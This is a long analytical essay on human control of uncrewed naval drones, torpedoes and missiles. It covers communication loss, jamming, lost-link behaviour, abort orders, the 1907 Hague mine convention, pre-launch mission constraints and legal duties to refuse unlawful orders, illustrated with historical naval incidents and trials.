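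In October 2026, Admiral Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, contrasted the success of uncrewed systems in Ukraine's land war with the difficulty of repeating it across 5,000 nautical miles of ocean, according to Shephard. The remark applies to fuel and repairs as much as to radio. A large USV at 12 knots would take about 17 days to cover that distance. If its link worked 99% of the time (an invented figure), it would still be out of contact for a total of more than four hours.

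Satellites also have limited capacity. Suppose 12 boats each need 2 megabits per second to send clear video, but the navy has only 6 megabits per second for all of them. Each boat gets a quarter of what it needs. An order to stop would still get through because it is a very short message, but the operator may no longer see the nets or the red cross that would be a reason to send it. The console can therefore show a working link even when the video is too poor for the operator to judge a target.

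An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise that masks the operator's signal. A jammer on the target ship has an advantage because it is close to the USV, while the operator's transmitter is far away. A USV at 35 knots takes nearly two minutes to cover the last 2 km, so a jammer with that range would prevent anyone from turning it away during that time. Ferries do not carry jammers, so the link is more likely to keep working during a mistaken attack on a lone ferry than during a lawful attack on a warship, unless one side is jamming a whole stretch of sea.

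A company can cut the link too. In February 2026 SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network, introduced a "white list" of permitted terminals in Ukraine. Unregistered Russian terminals lost their connection overnight, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says* (2026).

A navy sometimes breaks contact on purpose, because an enemy can trace a radio signal to the craft that sent it. The hull of Ukraine's Magura V5 drone boat rises only 1.6 feet above the water, which makes it harder to find by radar or heat, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. A boat that transmits video all day loses some of that advantage. A boat that isn't transmitting can still receive signals, so its operator could broadcast a general order to hold fire. But the operator would not know which vessel the boat was about to attack,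 and the boat could not request approval for an attack without transmitting.

### Under water

Radio barely reaches a submerged UUV, so it has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes 20 seconds to travel 30 km, and the reply takes another 20. With this delay, the operator who needed 18 seconds to stop an attack needs nearly a minute.

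Sound also carries very little data. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 bits per second, a 100-byte order takes less than a second to send, but a 50-kilobyte picture takes almost seven minutes. With travel time added, the operator's answer would reach the UUV more than seven minutes after the UUV began sending the picture. A ship at 12 knots would have moved about 2.7 km by then. An enemy may also hear the messages, since sound spreads in all directions.

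A cable avoids most of these communication problems. Nasu and Letts (2020) write in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* that most uncrewed underwater vehicles were still tethered to a surface ship and remotely controlled. But a tethered vehicle can go only as far as its cable, so the ship has to stay nearby. The other choice is to surface and raise an antenna, which gives the operator a good link for a few minutes but makes the vehicle visible to the enemy.

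### What a craft does when nobody answers

Lost-link behaviour is what a craft is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. Designers have four main choices.

| Behaviour | Risk to illegitimate targets | Risk to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | Low, apart from collisions on the way | An enemy can send the boat home by jamming it |
| Wait where it is | Low at first, but an armed boat may run out of fuel and drift into traffic | The target escapes, or an enemy finds the boat |
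| Continue without attacking | Low, apart from collisions | The boat misses targets until the link returns |
| Continue and attack | High, because nobody can refuse the software's mistakes | Lowest |

The last choice removes the human from the decision to attack whenever the link fails, even if the operator approves every attack at other times. In the strait with 200 contacts, the software made 3.8 correct nominations and 3.9 wrong ones, and the better operator caught 70% of the wrong ones. If the link is down a fifth of the time and nominations are spread evenly, boats that hold fire during those gaps make 3.0 lawful attacks and 0.9 wrongful ones. Boats that keep attacking make 3.8 lawful attacks and 1.7 wrongful ones, so half of the additional attacks are wrongful.

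Navies still have a serious reason to want boats that can fire after losing contact. If every boat instead holds fire, an enemy with a good jammer can stop the whole fleet from firing.

It is easier to justify letting a boat finish an attack that a person has already approved. If the boat had to abort whenever it lost its link, any warship with a jammer could escape. The operator has already identified the target as a warship, so the remaining dangers are that it surrenders, a civilian boat gets in the way, or the software loses track of it and follows another vessel. A careful design would let the boat continue only against that ship and only while its camera had an unbroken view of it.

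For all other attacks, a navy could use a regular "carry on" signal. The boat would be allowed to attack only while it kept receiving the signal, and the operator would stop an attack by switching it off. Losing radio contact would also stop the attack, whereas with an ordinary veto the attack would go ahead. In the earlier formula, *p*₄ is the chance that the order reaches a weapon that can still obey it. With this arrangement, no message would have to get through to stop the attack. The drawback is the same vulnerability to jamming.

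Another proposal is to put the operator's judgment into the orders beforehand. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a study for the missile maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) developed a way to write mission orders that both people and software can read, and to test those orders for consistency and in simulation. They conclude that humans can keep control over long distances and long periods even when an enemy disrupts communications. In their hardest scenario, an enemy makes a warship's electronic signals appear to come from a hospital ship. A swarm that reacts immediately attacks friendly or neutral shipping by mistake, but more deliberate tactics and constraints prevent this.

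Orders of this kind could prevent some mistakes, but following them does not put a human in or on the loop. For such deceptive conditions, Brutzman and colleagues themselves propose that a human confirm what the target is and authorise lethal force. A boat without a link can't get that confirmation, so it would have to hold fire in the scenario where a person is most needed.

### Drone boats in the Black Sea

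The makers of Ukraine's drone boats learned to worry about relying on a single communications link. The first boat, tested in June 2022, had only one Starlink channel, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024). According to an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, an attack on Sevastopol that September is believed to have failed because the boats were outside Starlink's range. The later Magura V5 combines satellite links with mesh radio, in which craft pass messages to one another, and has inertial navigation, which estimates position from the boat's own movements.

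Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, argues that Russia had no alternative to Starlink. Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026* reports his claim that Russia built drone boats for a major campaign, which collapsed when SpaceX blocked its access. The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026) describes a post in which he said that Russia sent boats with illicit Starlink terminals towards the Odesa region on 23 June, and that Ukraine destroyed them all. These claims come from an official on one side of the war. If he is right, losing the link protected everyone at sea, because the boats were of little use without an operator, but it also gave Russia a strong reason to build boats that can attack without one.

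Several boats have ended up far from anyone who could control them:

- On 20 March 2026 an American-made AEGIR-W washed ashore in northern Turkey with a live warhead. It was the fifth out-of-control surface drone on Turkish shores since September 2025, according to Yaylali (2026), in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*.
- In May fishermen at the Greek island of Lefkada found a Magura moving in circles with its engine running. Military specialists found detonators but no explosives, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026).
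- On 5 June a sea drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, as Newsday (2026) reported. Ukraine's navy said that Russian jamming had made it lose control of the boat.
- On 20 August a drone carrying explosives drifted to within several hundred metres of a Romanian gas platform, according to Ernst (2026), in *Naval drone carrying explosives destroyed near Romania's Neptun Alpha platform*. The analyst H. I. Sutton identified antennas that may have served two satellite links and a mesh radio, Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep* reports. Gulls were sitting on the hull.

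These finds are little evidence of how often links fail, because a boat that returns home or sinks does not wash up on a beach. It is also unclear from most of the accounts whether the radio, the engine or something else failed first. But returning and waiting, which look safe in the table, require fuel and a working engine and navigation system, and a boat without them drifts with its explosives still aboard.

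The Constanța incident also shows that self-destruction is a poor way to make a lost drone boat safe, since the boat exploded near an oil terminal. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine's navy had warned Romania, and the Romanian defence minister said the warning gave people time to evacuate. Designers could instead make a lost boat disarm its warhead or sink, but its operators would still need to know whom to warn.

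### After release

A person with a perfect link to the launching craft may still have no link to the weapon it has fired. When a homing missile's seeker switches on, several ships may be in view, and its settings may favour the nearest ship or the one with the strongest echo, although neither distance nor echo strength shows which ship is a lawful target.

A longer flight increases the area the seeker may have to search. A missile that travels 65 miles at 684 miles per hour takes nearly six minutes. In that time a warship at 30 knots can move about 5.3 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 88 square kilometres. If other vessels are scattered at random with an average of one per 100 square kilometres, there is about a 58% chance that at least one is inside the circle.

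Those speed and range figures are for the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile. On 12 December 1988 a US Navy F/A-18 fired a practice Harpoon without explosives at a hulk off Hawaii. The missile instead homed on the Indian merchant ship Jagvivek and killed a crewman. A Navy spokesman said the pilot had fired from beyond visual range of both ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988).

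The Navy had closed the area to shipping and said that the Jagvivek should not have been there. The ship's captain replied that he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that the range had told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the missile hit. Whoever was right, someone could have prevented the death by checking where the ship was before the launch. The spokesman said that the Navy normally searched the area thoroughly first, and that he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day. After the launch, a pilot who could not see the freighter had no reason to call the missile back, even if he could have.

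On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese patrol ship at the Zuoying naval base accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while its crew were preparing for an exercise. According to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), the missile flew about 75 km and passed through the stern of a fishing boat without exploding. It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured three other people.

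A ministry source told Defense News (2016) that a sailor had switched the system from simulation to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. If so, the missile hit a real ship while flying towards the simulated target. The source expressed surprise that the missile had worked so well against a small carbon-fibre hull.

The ministry's later investigation found several chances to prevent the launch. Chen, in *MND explains cause of missile incident*, reports that a petty officer connected four plugs that carry launch orders to the missiles instead of two. Only two of the four missiles had safety devices. The petty officer accidentally hit the launch button after his supervisor had left the room. The supervisor could have prevented the launch by staying, as could a colleague by handing over only two plugs. According to the South China Morning Post, there were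 about two minutes after launch. That would have been plenty of time for an operator who needs 18 seconds, if the missile accepted an abort order and somebody knew that a fishing boat was in its path.

On 10 May 2020, the Iranian frigate Jamaran fired a Noor anti-ship missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman and hit the Iranian support ship Konarak. At least 19 sailors died and 15 were injured (Dahlgren, *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident*, 2020). The Konarak had just put out the practice target and, according to state television, had not moved far enough away (AFP, *19 dead as Iran warship hit by 'friendly fire' in tense Gulf*, 2020). A missile's seeker would have the same difficulty telling a ferry from a warship beside it. The frigate's crew had an easier task than the American pilot because they knew which ship had placed the target. They could have waited for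 the Konarak to report a safe distance and checked it on radar.

Two of the three ships were on the same side as the crew that fired, and all three accidents happened in training. In a war, fewer of the crews nearby would expect a missile or be able to report their position to the crew firing it.

### Calling a weapon back

Controllers can use a communications link to send a launched weapon an abort order, which makes it miss, shut down or destroy itself, or a retargeting order, which sends it somewhere else. They can already send the Tactical Tomahawk to a new target, and a submarine can steer some torpedoes through a thin wire that unreels behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect this wire.

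An abort helps only if the operator learns something new after release. The Patriot crew that killed Nathan White in 2003 could have aborted their interceptor, but they thought its target was a missile. The seeker can provide new information if it can send back a picture of what it has found. Suppose it finds a ship from 10 km away. At the Harpoon's speed, the missile is 33 seconds from impact, so the operator who needs 18 seconds has 15 to spare. The Taiwanese missile, which averaged about 625 metres per second, would hit after 16 seconds, and the order would arrive 2 seconds too late.

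The link would be more useful if an aircraft or another boat watched the target throughout the flight. Its operator could see a ferry approaching minutes before the seeker switched on. This needs a second craft and a second link, and both have to work when the enemy has most reason to jam them.

Improving a missile's guidance is sometimes cheaper than making it possible to recall, but it addresses a different problem. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Ships Ahoy! The Harpoon Missile Family*, upgrades to the Harpoon added satellite navigation and improved its ability to distinguish a ship from nearby land. A missile with a more accurate position fix is less likely to search the wrong water. It may still find a freighter in the right water, and nobody can call it back unless it also has a receiver for that order.

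Retargeting is riskier than aborting. Aborting, like refusing a nominated target, can only prevent attacks if the weapon comes down in empty water. Retargeting starts a new attack, and the operator has to judge the new target before the weapon runs out of fuel. An enemy who learned to fake abort orders could save its own ships, but fake retargeting orders might let it send the weapon into a hospital ship. A navy could therefore let any of several people abort a weapon but require the full approval procedure for a new target.

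A weapon also needs its own rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. If a missile aborts whenever it loses contact, jamming will defeat it. If it flies on, the operator can recall it only until the first interruption.

### Mines and the 1907 convention

Mines have sunk ships without a supervisor for well over a century. The widespread use of contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905 led states to agree Hague Convention VIII in 1907. Article I, in the text on the US State Department site, has three prohibitions that concern loss of control:

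- laying unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
- laying anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings
- using torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark

The Convention permits anchored mines that nobody is watching, but the states that lay them must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. The drafters relied on a fixed position, a warning and a disarming mechanism to protect ships because no person would be there to do it.

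The Convention is weak as treaty law. It applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined. The Dutch government's treaty database, in *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, lists a signature by Argentina but no ratification, so the Convention would not have applied between Britain and Argentina in 1982. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern mines that react to sound or magnetism. But he concludes that it has influenced customary law. Nasu and Letts likewise write that states have applied its basic restrictions to naval mines more generally.

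Whether those restrictions cover an armed UUV depends on its classification. Nasu and Letts compare three possibilities without choosing one. A warship may carry out attacks, and the rules on drifting mines do not apply to it. A torpedo must sink or become harmless after it misses. A mine must meet the requirements on control, precautions and warnings. Some existing weapons already combine features of mines and torpedoes. The American CAPTOR was a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, and the Submarine Launched Mobile Mine travels to a chosen place by itself and waits there.

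Nasu and Letts expect states to treat a craft built for a single attack as a torpedo, but think the label fits a reusable craft less well. They also point out that it is unclear when a craft that steers itself has "missed". A torpedo that passes under a ship has plainly missed, but an explosive boat can turn round and try again for hours. A navy could settle this in advance by having the boat disarm after one failed run and wait for a new approval. The boat found on the Turkish beach with a live warhead shows why the rule on torpedoes would be useful for such boats, even if lawyers do not class them as torpedoes.

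The rule on unanchored mines is harder to transfer to a UUV. An operator who hears from a UUV every six hours does not control it between contacts and could not stop it from attacking a passing ferry. If the UUV had to disarm after an hour without contact, it would need to surface every hour or spend most of its patrol unarmed, and a navy hunting submarines would object to both. A possible compromise, based on the rules for anchored mines, is to let the UUV stay armed without contact only inside a small area that the navy has announced. Announcing the area would show the enemy where to look, but it would also keep some enemy ships away, which is often the purpose of a minefield.

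In an hour, a mine in a one-knot current drifts one nautical mile, while a UUV at 4 knots covers four and a USV at 35 knots covers 35. The areas the two craft could reach are therefore 16 and 1,225 times as large as the mine's. To give shipping the protection the 1907 rule was meant to provide, a limit for these craft would have to restrict how far they may go as well as how long they stay armed.

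## Limits built in before launch

A limit on distance or time still works when nobody can communicate with the craft, because the craft's own software applies it. Before launch, a commander can also specify which kinds of vessel a USV or UUV may attack, how many attacks it may make, what must confirm a target, and when it must break off.

### Six limits and what they miss

Each limit rules out some unlawful attacks and leaves others possible. The examples in the table are illustrative.

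| Limit | Example | Unlawful attack it prevents | Unlawful attack it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside a box 10 miles wide | On a ferry in the shipping lane outside | On a neutral ship that enters the box |
| Duration | Disarm after six hours | On a warship the next day, after its navy has surrendered | On a warship that surrenders in the second hour |
| Target type | Submarines only | On a fishing boat | On a neutral navy's submarine |
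| Number of attacks | Two at most | On the third boat in a misidentified fishing fleet | On the first two boats |
| Confirmation | Camera and radio receiver must agree | On a hospital ship near a decoy that imitates a warship's radar | On a trawler that misleads both sensors |
| Breaking off | Turn away if the target shows a white flag | On a warship whose flag the camera can see | On a burning warship whose crew cannot signal |

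An area limit works only if the boat can track its position accurately. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation, and the boat's position estimate drifts by up to one mile an hour. After five hours, the boat would have to stay five miles inside every edge to guarantee that it remained within the limit. In a box ten miles on each side, only the center is that far from every edge. A careful design would stop the boat from attacking once its position became too uncertain.

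A time limit prevents the craft from acting on old information. If events that affect the lawfulness of an attack, such as a surrender or the arrival of a neutral ship, happen at random about once every ten hours, the chance that none has happened after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10), which is about 90% after one hour, 55% after six and 9% after a day. The craft must also become harmless when the time runs out. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) derives this requirement from the rules on mines, which exist partly to protect shipping after a war.

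Limits on target type help most where few civilian vessels resemble the target. Sparrow and Lucas, two philosophers who study military ethics, think submarines are an especially easy case. Few civilian submarines are similar to military ones in size or sound, and those few mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. A stricter rule would allow attacks only on ships that are themselves firing. This would protect merchant ships that aren't firing, but Sparrow and Lucas point out that it would make autonomous craft much less useful for strikes or for keeping an enemy out of an area. The rule also wouldn't protect a neutral frigate that was firing at pirates.

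A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage without making any single attack more likely to be lawful. In the strait with 200 contacts, about half of the software's nominations were wrong. If the boats may attack only twice and the nominations arrive in random order, about one of the two attacks will be wrongful.

A commander could require human confirmation only when the system estimates that the risk of an unlawful attack exceeds a set threshold, an arrangement Sparrow and Lucas call "supervised autonomy". They object that estimating this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. If the software misidentified a ferry as a landing ship and assigned that identification a high probability, the system could attack without human confirmation.

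Surrender is difficult to provide for before launch because it can take many forms. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons could recognise. Until then, software would have to interpret flags, lights and changes in a ship's behaviour. They add that a ship too badly damaged to fight or signal is not necessarily a morally legitimate target, even if the law permits attacking it.

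These limits protect people best when used together, because a small area and a short time let the commander check what is there. For a three-hour mission off one harbour, the commander can look up the ferry timetable and have an aircraft count the fishing boats, which nobody can do for a month-long patrol across an ocean.

### The ethical control method

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, have developed "ethical control", a way to write such limits into a craft's orders. It grew out of their work on underwater vehicles, which began in the early 1990s. Their first vehicle, Phoenix, used software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning, and they concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a simpler logic with a fixed set of steps and outcomes, so the researchers could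 check every possible outcome.

Brutzman and colleagues divide a mission into phases, each with a goal such as "search" or "rendezvous". A goal can end in success, failure or an exception, and the order specifies what the craft does next in each case. An exception occurs when the craft breaches a constraint or is about to, and may lead it to wait for instructions. Constraints include safe zones that the craft must respect, periods when it needs permission, and time limits.

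A sample order in Brutzman (2020), *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, shows how this works for an unarmed UUV. The vehicle first searches area A. If the search succeeds, it takes samples there, and if the search fails, it goes on to search area B. It also goes on to search area B if the sampling succeeds, but heads for the recovery point if the sampling fails. After searching area B, it goes to a meeting in area C and then to the recovery point. If only success and failure are counted as outcomes, this order allows 18 sequences of events, few enough for a person to read them all. An order that lets the vehicle repeat a step also needs a rule for stopping, such as a maximum number of attempts or a minimum battery level.

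The planners then check the order in several ways before launch:

1. Software checks the format, for example that every number is within its permitted range.
2. Other software looks for contradictions and omissions. Its rules require, for instance, that a mission start with exactly one goal.
3. The planners run the mission in a simulator.
4. An officer reads the order and approves it only if they understand it. Brutzman argues that an order an officer cannot fully review is probably badly defined.

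These checks can confirm that an order contains the right limits, but not that the craft can obey them. Two of Brutzman's rules say that a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify all of the mission's constraints and achieve all of its goals. He notes beside each rule that it "cannot be expressed" in the formal logic that the checking software uses. An order that forbids attacks on hospital ships could therefore pass the checks even if the boat's camera could not make out a red cross. Engineers would have to test the camera separately.

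Brutzman and colleagues insist on human permission for lethal force. In their pirate scenario, a commander must confirm the boats' identity and order the use of force. But they write that supervisors may authorise critical steps "either in real-time or in advance", with the permission stored in the craft's memory. If the stored permission covers any vessel that fits a description, no person approves the individual attack, and without a working communications link, no one can intervene.

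They developed four missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | What the craft has to do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find a sailor and stay close until rescue | Work beside a ship whose crew can take manual control |
| Lifeboat tracking | Find and follow a lifeboat beyond the horizon | Distance and interrupted communications |
| Pirate attack | Warn pirates away from a merchant ship, then attack if a commander permits | Lethal force and gradual escalation |
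| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to a warship's signals that seem to come from a hospital ship | An enemy who tries to deceive the craft |

In the decoy mission, adding an identity check and human permission to the orders prevents the mistaken attack. This result does not show how often a real craft would spot the deception, because the planners wrote the identity check into the scenario as a step. For future work, Brutzman and colleagues list trials with real craft and automatic testing of every branch in every mission.

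### Is judgment before launch human control?

A commander who writes careful orders has exercised judgment. People disagree about whether that judgment amounts to human control over an attack that happens hours later.

One argument for relying on limits set before launch is that commanders have long fired shells, torpedoes and missiles they cannot recall, and few people would say these attacks lacked human control. Sparrow and Lucas write that if an enemy ship surrenders after a crewed submarine has launched its torpedo, the ship's destruction "would be a tragedy but not a crime".

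Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that people cannot speed up careful reasoning to match a fast weapon, and that their attention fades when they watch a slow one. The best judgment may therefore come earlier, from people who are not in a hurry. A week before the Vincennes incident, officers at a desk could have studied the airline routes without being under fire.

The argument against relying on such limits is that circumstances change after launch. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons effectively, and to intervene and switch them off in time. Sparrow and Lucas also cite writers who see the laws of war as demands on the person who decides to kill. On that view, a weapon cannot comply if human will is absent at the moment of attack, however few mistakes it makes.

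The comparison with a torpedo is persuasive when the delay is short and the commander has a particular ship in mind, as a submarine captain usually does. A commander who sends a USV to attack "enemy missile boats" for three days has approved a type of target without knowing which vessels will fit the description. Sparrow and Lucas also suspect that a delay of days instead of hours could make a weapon too indiscriminate.

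The legal requirements may depend on whether an autonomous craft is a weapon or a vessel. If it is a weapon, legality depends on what the officer knew when deploying it. If it is a vessel, it apparently has to be able to recognise a surrender, as the crew of a warship must. A navy will find it hard to claim a warship's legal rights for an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) while arguing that the USV need not recognise a surrender because it is a weapon.

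Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" to make the earlier judgment more thorough. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The group would run the craft through simulations at a human pace, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up long patrols. The directive would describe the craft and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may perform, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the craft to keep records for later review.

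Advance care directives have helped some patients, but Devitt cites plenty of evidence that they are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. She answers that a machine can have a narrower set of functions than a person and will not change its mind about the agreement. This solves only part of the problem, because traffic in a busy strait changes as unpredictably as a patient's condition, and a machine that never departs from its instructions will follow them even when they are wrong. Also, unlike patients with care directives, the people put at risk by a machine's directive have not agreed to it.

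The proposal would still improve on a vague order, because someone would have to write down what the craft should do if its target stops or a ferry appears. Devitt argues only that a state that considers the use of an autonomous weapon justified should have to set out the justification in such a document, not that the document makes any particular weapon acceptable. Her chapter does not test the proposed process.

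### Arkin's argument and war at sea

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines with the right constraints could eventually respect the laws of war better than people do. He reasons that a robot does not need to fire first to save itself, feels no fear or anger, and need not reject evidence because it contradicts earlier assumptions. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules.

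The Vincennes is a good example for him, because Aegis had the airliner's altitude right. A rule that blocked the launch unless the recorded altitude was falling would have saved 290 people that day. (It might also have blocked a justified shot at an attacker that was not diving.)

Sparrow and Lucas disagree with each other about how far machines could improve on people. Lucas thinks that better judgments of proportionality are an important part of what autonomous weapons promise. Sparrow thinks that these judgments require an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Both accept that telling civilians from fighters is generally easier at sea than on land, but they name four cases that remain hard:

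- A neutral warship may resemble an enemy one, so the software has to consider its past movements and behaviour.
- A ship may have surrendered.
- A ship may be too damaged to fight.
- A merchant ship may or may not be carrying troops or otherwise helping the enemy's military action.

The absence of fear does not help software avoid unlawful attacks unless the software can also recognise the facts. Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as a missile because its criteria were too broad, not because of fear. An ethical governor can block an attack on a hospital ship only if it has information identifying the ship as one.

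Arkin's comparison of a robot with a frightened person also overlooks the operator of an uncrewed boat, who may be sitting safely ashore. Removing the crew removes much of the fear, whether or not a person still approves each attack. A navy could also install the governor and keep the operator, so that either could block an attack. Arkin's argument therefore supports adding constraints more strongly than it supports removing people.

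Crews and autonomous boats with the same error rate can pose different dangers. Suppose each of 100 crews, and each of 100 boats running identical software, has a 1% chance of attacking a fishing fleet by mistake. Both groups would average one mistaken attack. The crews will tend to make their mistakes separately, but a shared software fault could cause all 100 boats to attack on the same afternoon.

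Sparrow and Lucas also raise a moral objection to relying on error rates at all. They observe that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so there may be something wrong with defending a weapon only because it makes no more mistakes than people. They leave the question open. For the crew of a fishing boat, a system shown to make fewer mistakes is plainly better.

Sparrow and Lucas's strongest argument for more human involvement comes from the duty to take feasible precautions. The law does not expect sailors to accept unlimited danger to identify a target, but an uncrewed craft has no sailors aboard, so it could reasonably be required to do more. An uncrewed underwater vehicle might have to surface, use active sonar (which sends out pulses of sound and reveals the vehicle's position), or wait for a person's authorisation. In its strongest form, this argument implies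 that every fully autonomous attack is unethical.

Navies reply that the craft is valuable and that losing it may endanger friendly forces that depend on it. These points are fair when a UUV is protecting a convoy, but much weaker when an expendable explosive boat is following a lone freighter, because the boat's owner already expects to lose it.

The same reasoning applies to rescue. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that larger armed craft could carry inflatable life rafts or emergency beacons for people in the water. They also warn that even a very accurate weapon could keep merchant ships in port if their owners feared it. A navy could overlook this harm if it measured only the weapon's error rate.

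### What tests and legal reviews can show

Tests can settle some of these questions much better than others. Engineers can check that a boat stops attacking after two attacks or disarms after six hours. They can jam its satellite navigation near the edge of its permitted area and see whether it stays inside. These trials need to include damaged equipment and flat batteries, but engineers know what the right result is.

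Limits that depend on recognition are harder to test. By the 3/*n* estimate used earlier for trials of crews, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a wrongful attack. Testing ten kinds of protected vessel to that standard, each in four kinds of weather, would take about 12,000 trials. Most would have to be simulated, and a simulator includes only the problems its designers thought of.

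An enemy may also create conditions that the tests did not include. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it has detected cardboard wheels placed to fool it. At sea, an enemy could do the same with a false radar signal. Testers will learn more by trying hard to deceive the craft than by showing it 300 clear pictures.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to conduct a legal review of each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can conclude that a weapon is lawful only within certain limits, such as against submarines in deep water for six hours at a time. They cannot approve each later attack, because they do not know which ships will be present.

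In Australia's system, as Devitt describes it, legal review and testing come after a weapon is designed and before the government and commanders decide how to use it. Commanders later set targeting permissions and operating limits for each operation. This order makes sense, but it allows someone to widen the limits after the reviewers have finished. Wider limits were one reason American defence leaders worried about the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. If a navy tests a USV for six hours in an empty bay and then sends it into a crowded strait for three days, it has very little evidence about how the USV will behave there.

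## Unlawful orders and responsibility for a wrongful attack

A commander who can widen a boat's limits after the legal review can also order it to attack a vessel that the law protects. Human supervision guards against the software's mistakes only if the people in charge want to comply with the law. An operator who is willing to sink a hospital ship will not stop an attack on it, even if they hear of the attack in time, recognise the ship and have a perfect link to the weapon.

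An operator who only approves or rejects targets nominated by the software can't add others, but a commander can. If the commander adds an illegitimate target, the people aboard it depend on a subordinate refusing the order.

### The duty to refuse

On 27 June 1918 the German submarine U-86 torpedoed the hospital ship Llandovery Castle off southern Ireland. *Massacre of Canadian Army Medical Corps personnel*, a history of the case, cites survivors who said that many of the 234 dead had reached lifeboats, which the submarine then rammed and fired on. The captain, Helmut Patzig, evaded trial. In 1921 the German supreme court at Leipzig convicted two of his officers, Dithmar and Boldt, even though they had acted on his orders.

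The Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court that tried Germans after the Second World War, quoted the Leipzig judges' reasoning. The judges said that a subordinate need not question an order and can normally assume it is legal. They made an exception for orders that everybody, including the accused, knows to be against the law "without any doubt whatever". The judges called such orders rare but thought the order in this case was one. They also noted that the officers had quickly learned the facts by questioning people in the lifeboats.

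The same court acquitted the accused in the case of another hospital ship, the Dover Castle, because they had not known that their order was illegal. *Law Reports Vol 1* records that defence lawyers cited the contrast between the two cases in a later trial. An operator whose screen shows a white hull with red crosses is in much the same position as Dithmar and Boldt. If the screen shows only "troop transport, confirmed", the operator is closer to the accused in the Dover Castle case, though the patients on board are in equal danger.

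That later trial concerned the Greek steamship Peleus, which the German submarine U-852 sank in mid-Atlantic on 13 March 1944. Most of the 35 crew seem to have reached rafts or wreckage. The Germans fired machine guns and threw grenades at them, and only three survived. Heinz Eck, the submarine's commander, said he had wanted to destroy the wreckage because aircraft could use it to find him. He admitted knowing that the survivors would die.

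A British military court tried Eck and four of his crew in Hamburg in October 1945. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Peleus Trial* (1947), the judge advocate, who advised the court on law, accepted that no sailor can carry a library of international law. But he thought the illegality of killing helpless survivors "must have been obvious to the most rudimentary intelligence". He left open whether anyone may ever kill an unarmed person to save their own life. Eck had stayed for five hours shooting at wreckage when he could have left at full speed, and a patch of oil would have marked the place anyway.

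The chief engineer, Hans Lenz, told Eck that he disagreed with the order, then went below. Later he saw a sailor about to fire. He thought the man unworthy to carry out such an order, so he took the machine gun from him and fired it himself. The court sentenced Lenz to life imprisonment and the sailor to 15 years. Eck, another officer and the ship's doctor were executed. The doctor testified that he knew what the Geneva Convention was, but did not know whether his regulations allowed him to refuse an order that broke it.

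Lenz's objection saved nobody because Eck had other men to do the shooting. A refusal is a safeguard only if it stops the attack as well as keeping one person out of it.

An ICRC teaching text states that a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty of a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. The text describes this rule as simple to state but very difficult to act on.

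### American strikes on alleged drug boats

The United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific since 2 September 2025. The attacks had killed at least 246 people as of the 30 November 2026 strike, according to DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026). People chose these targets, so the campaign is evidence about human decisions, not software.

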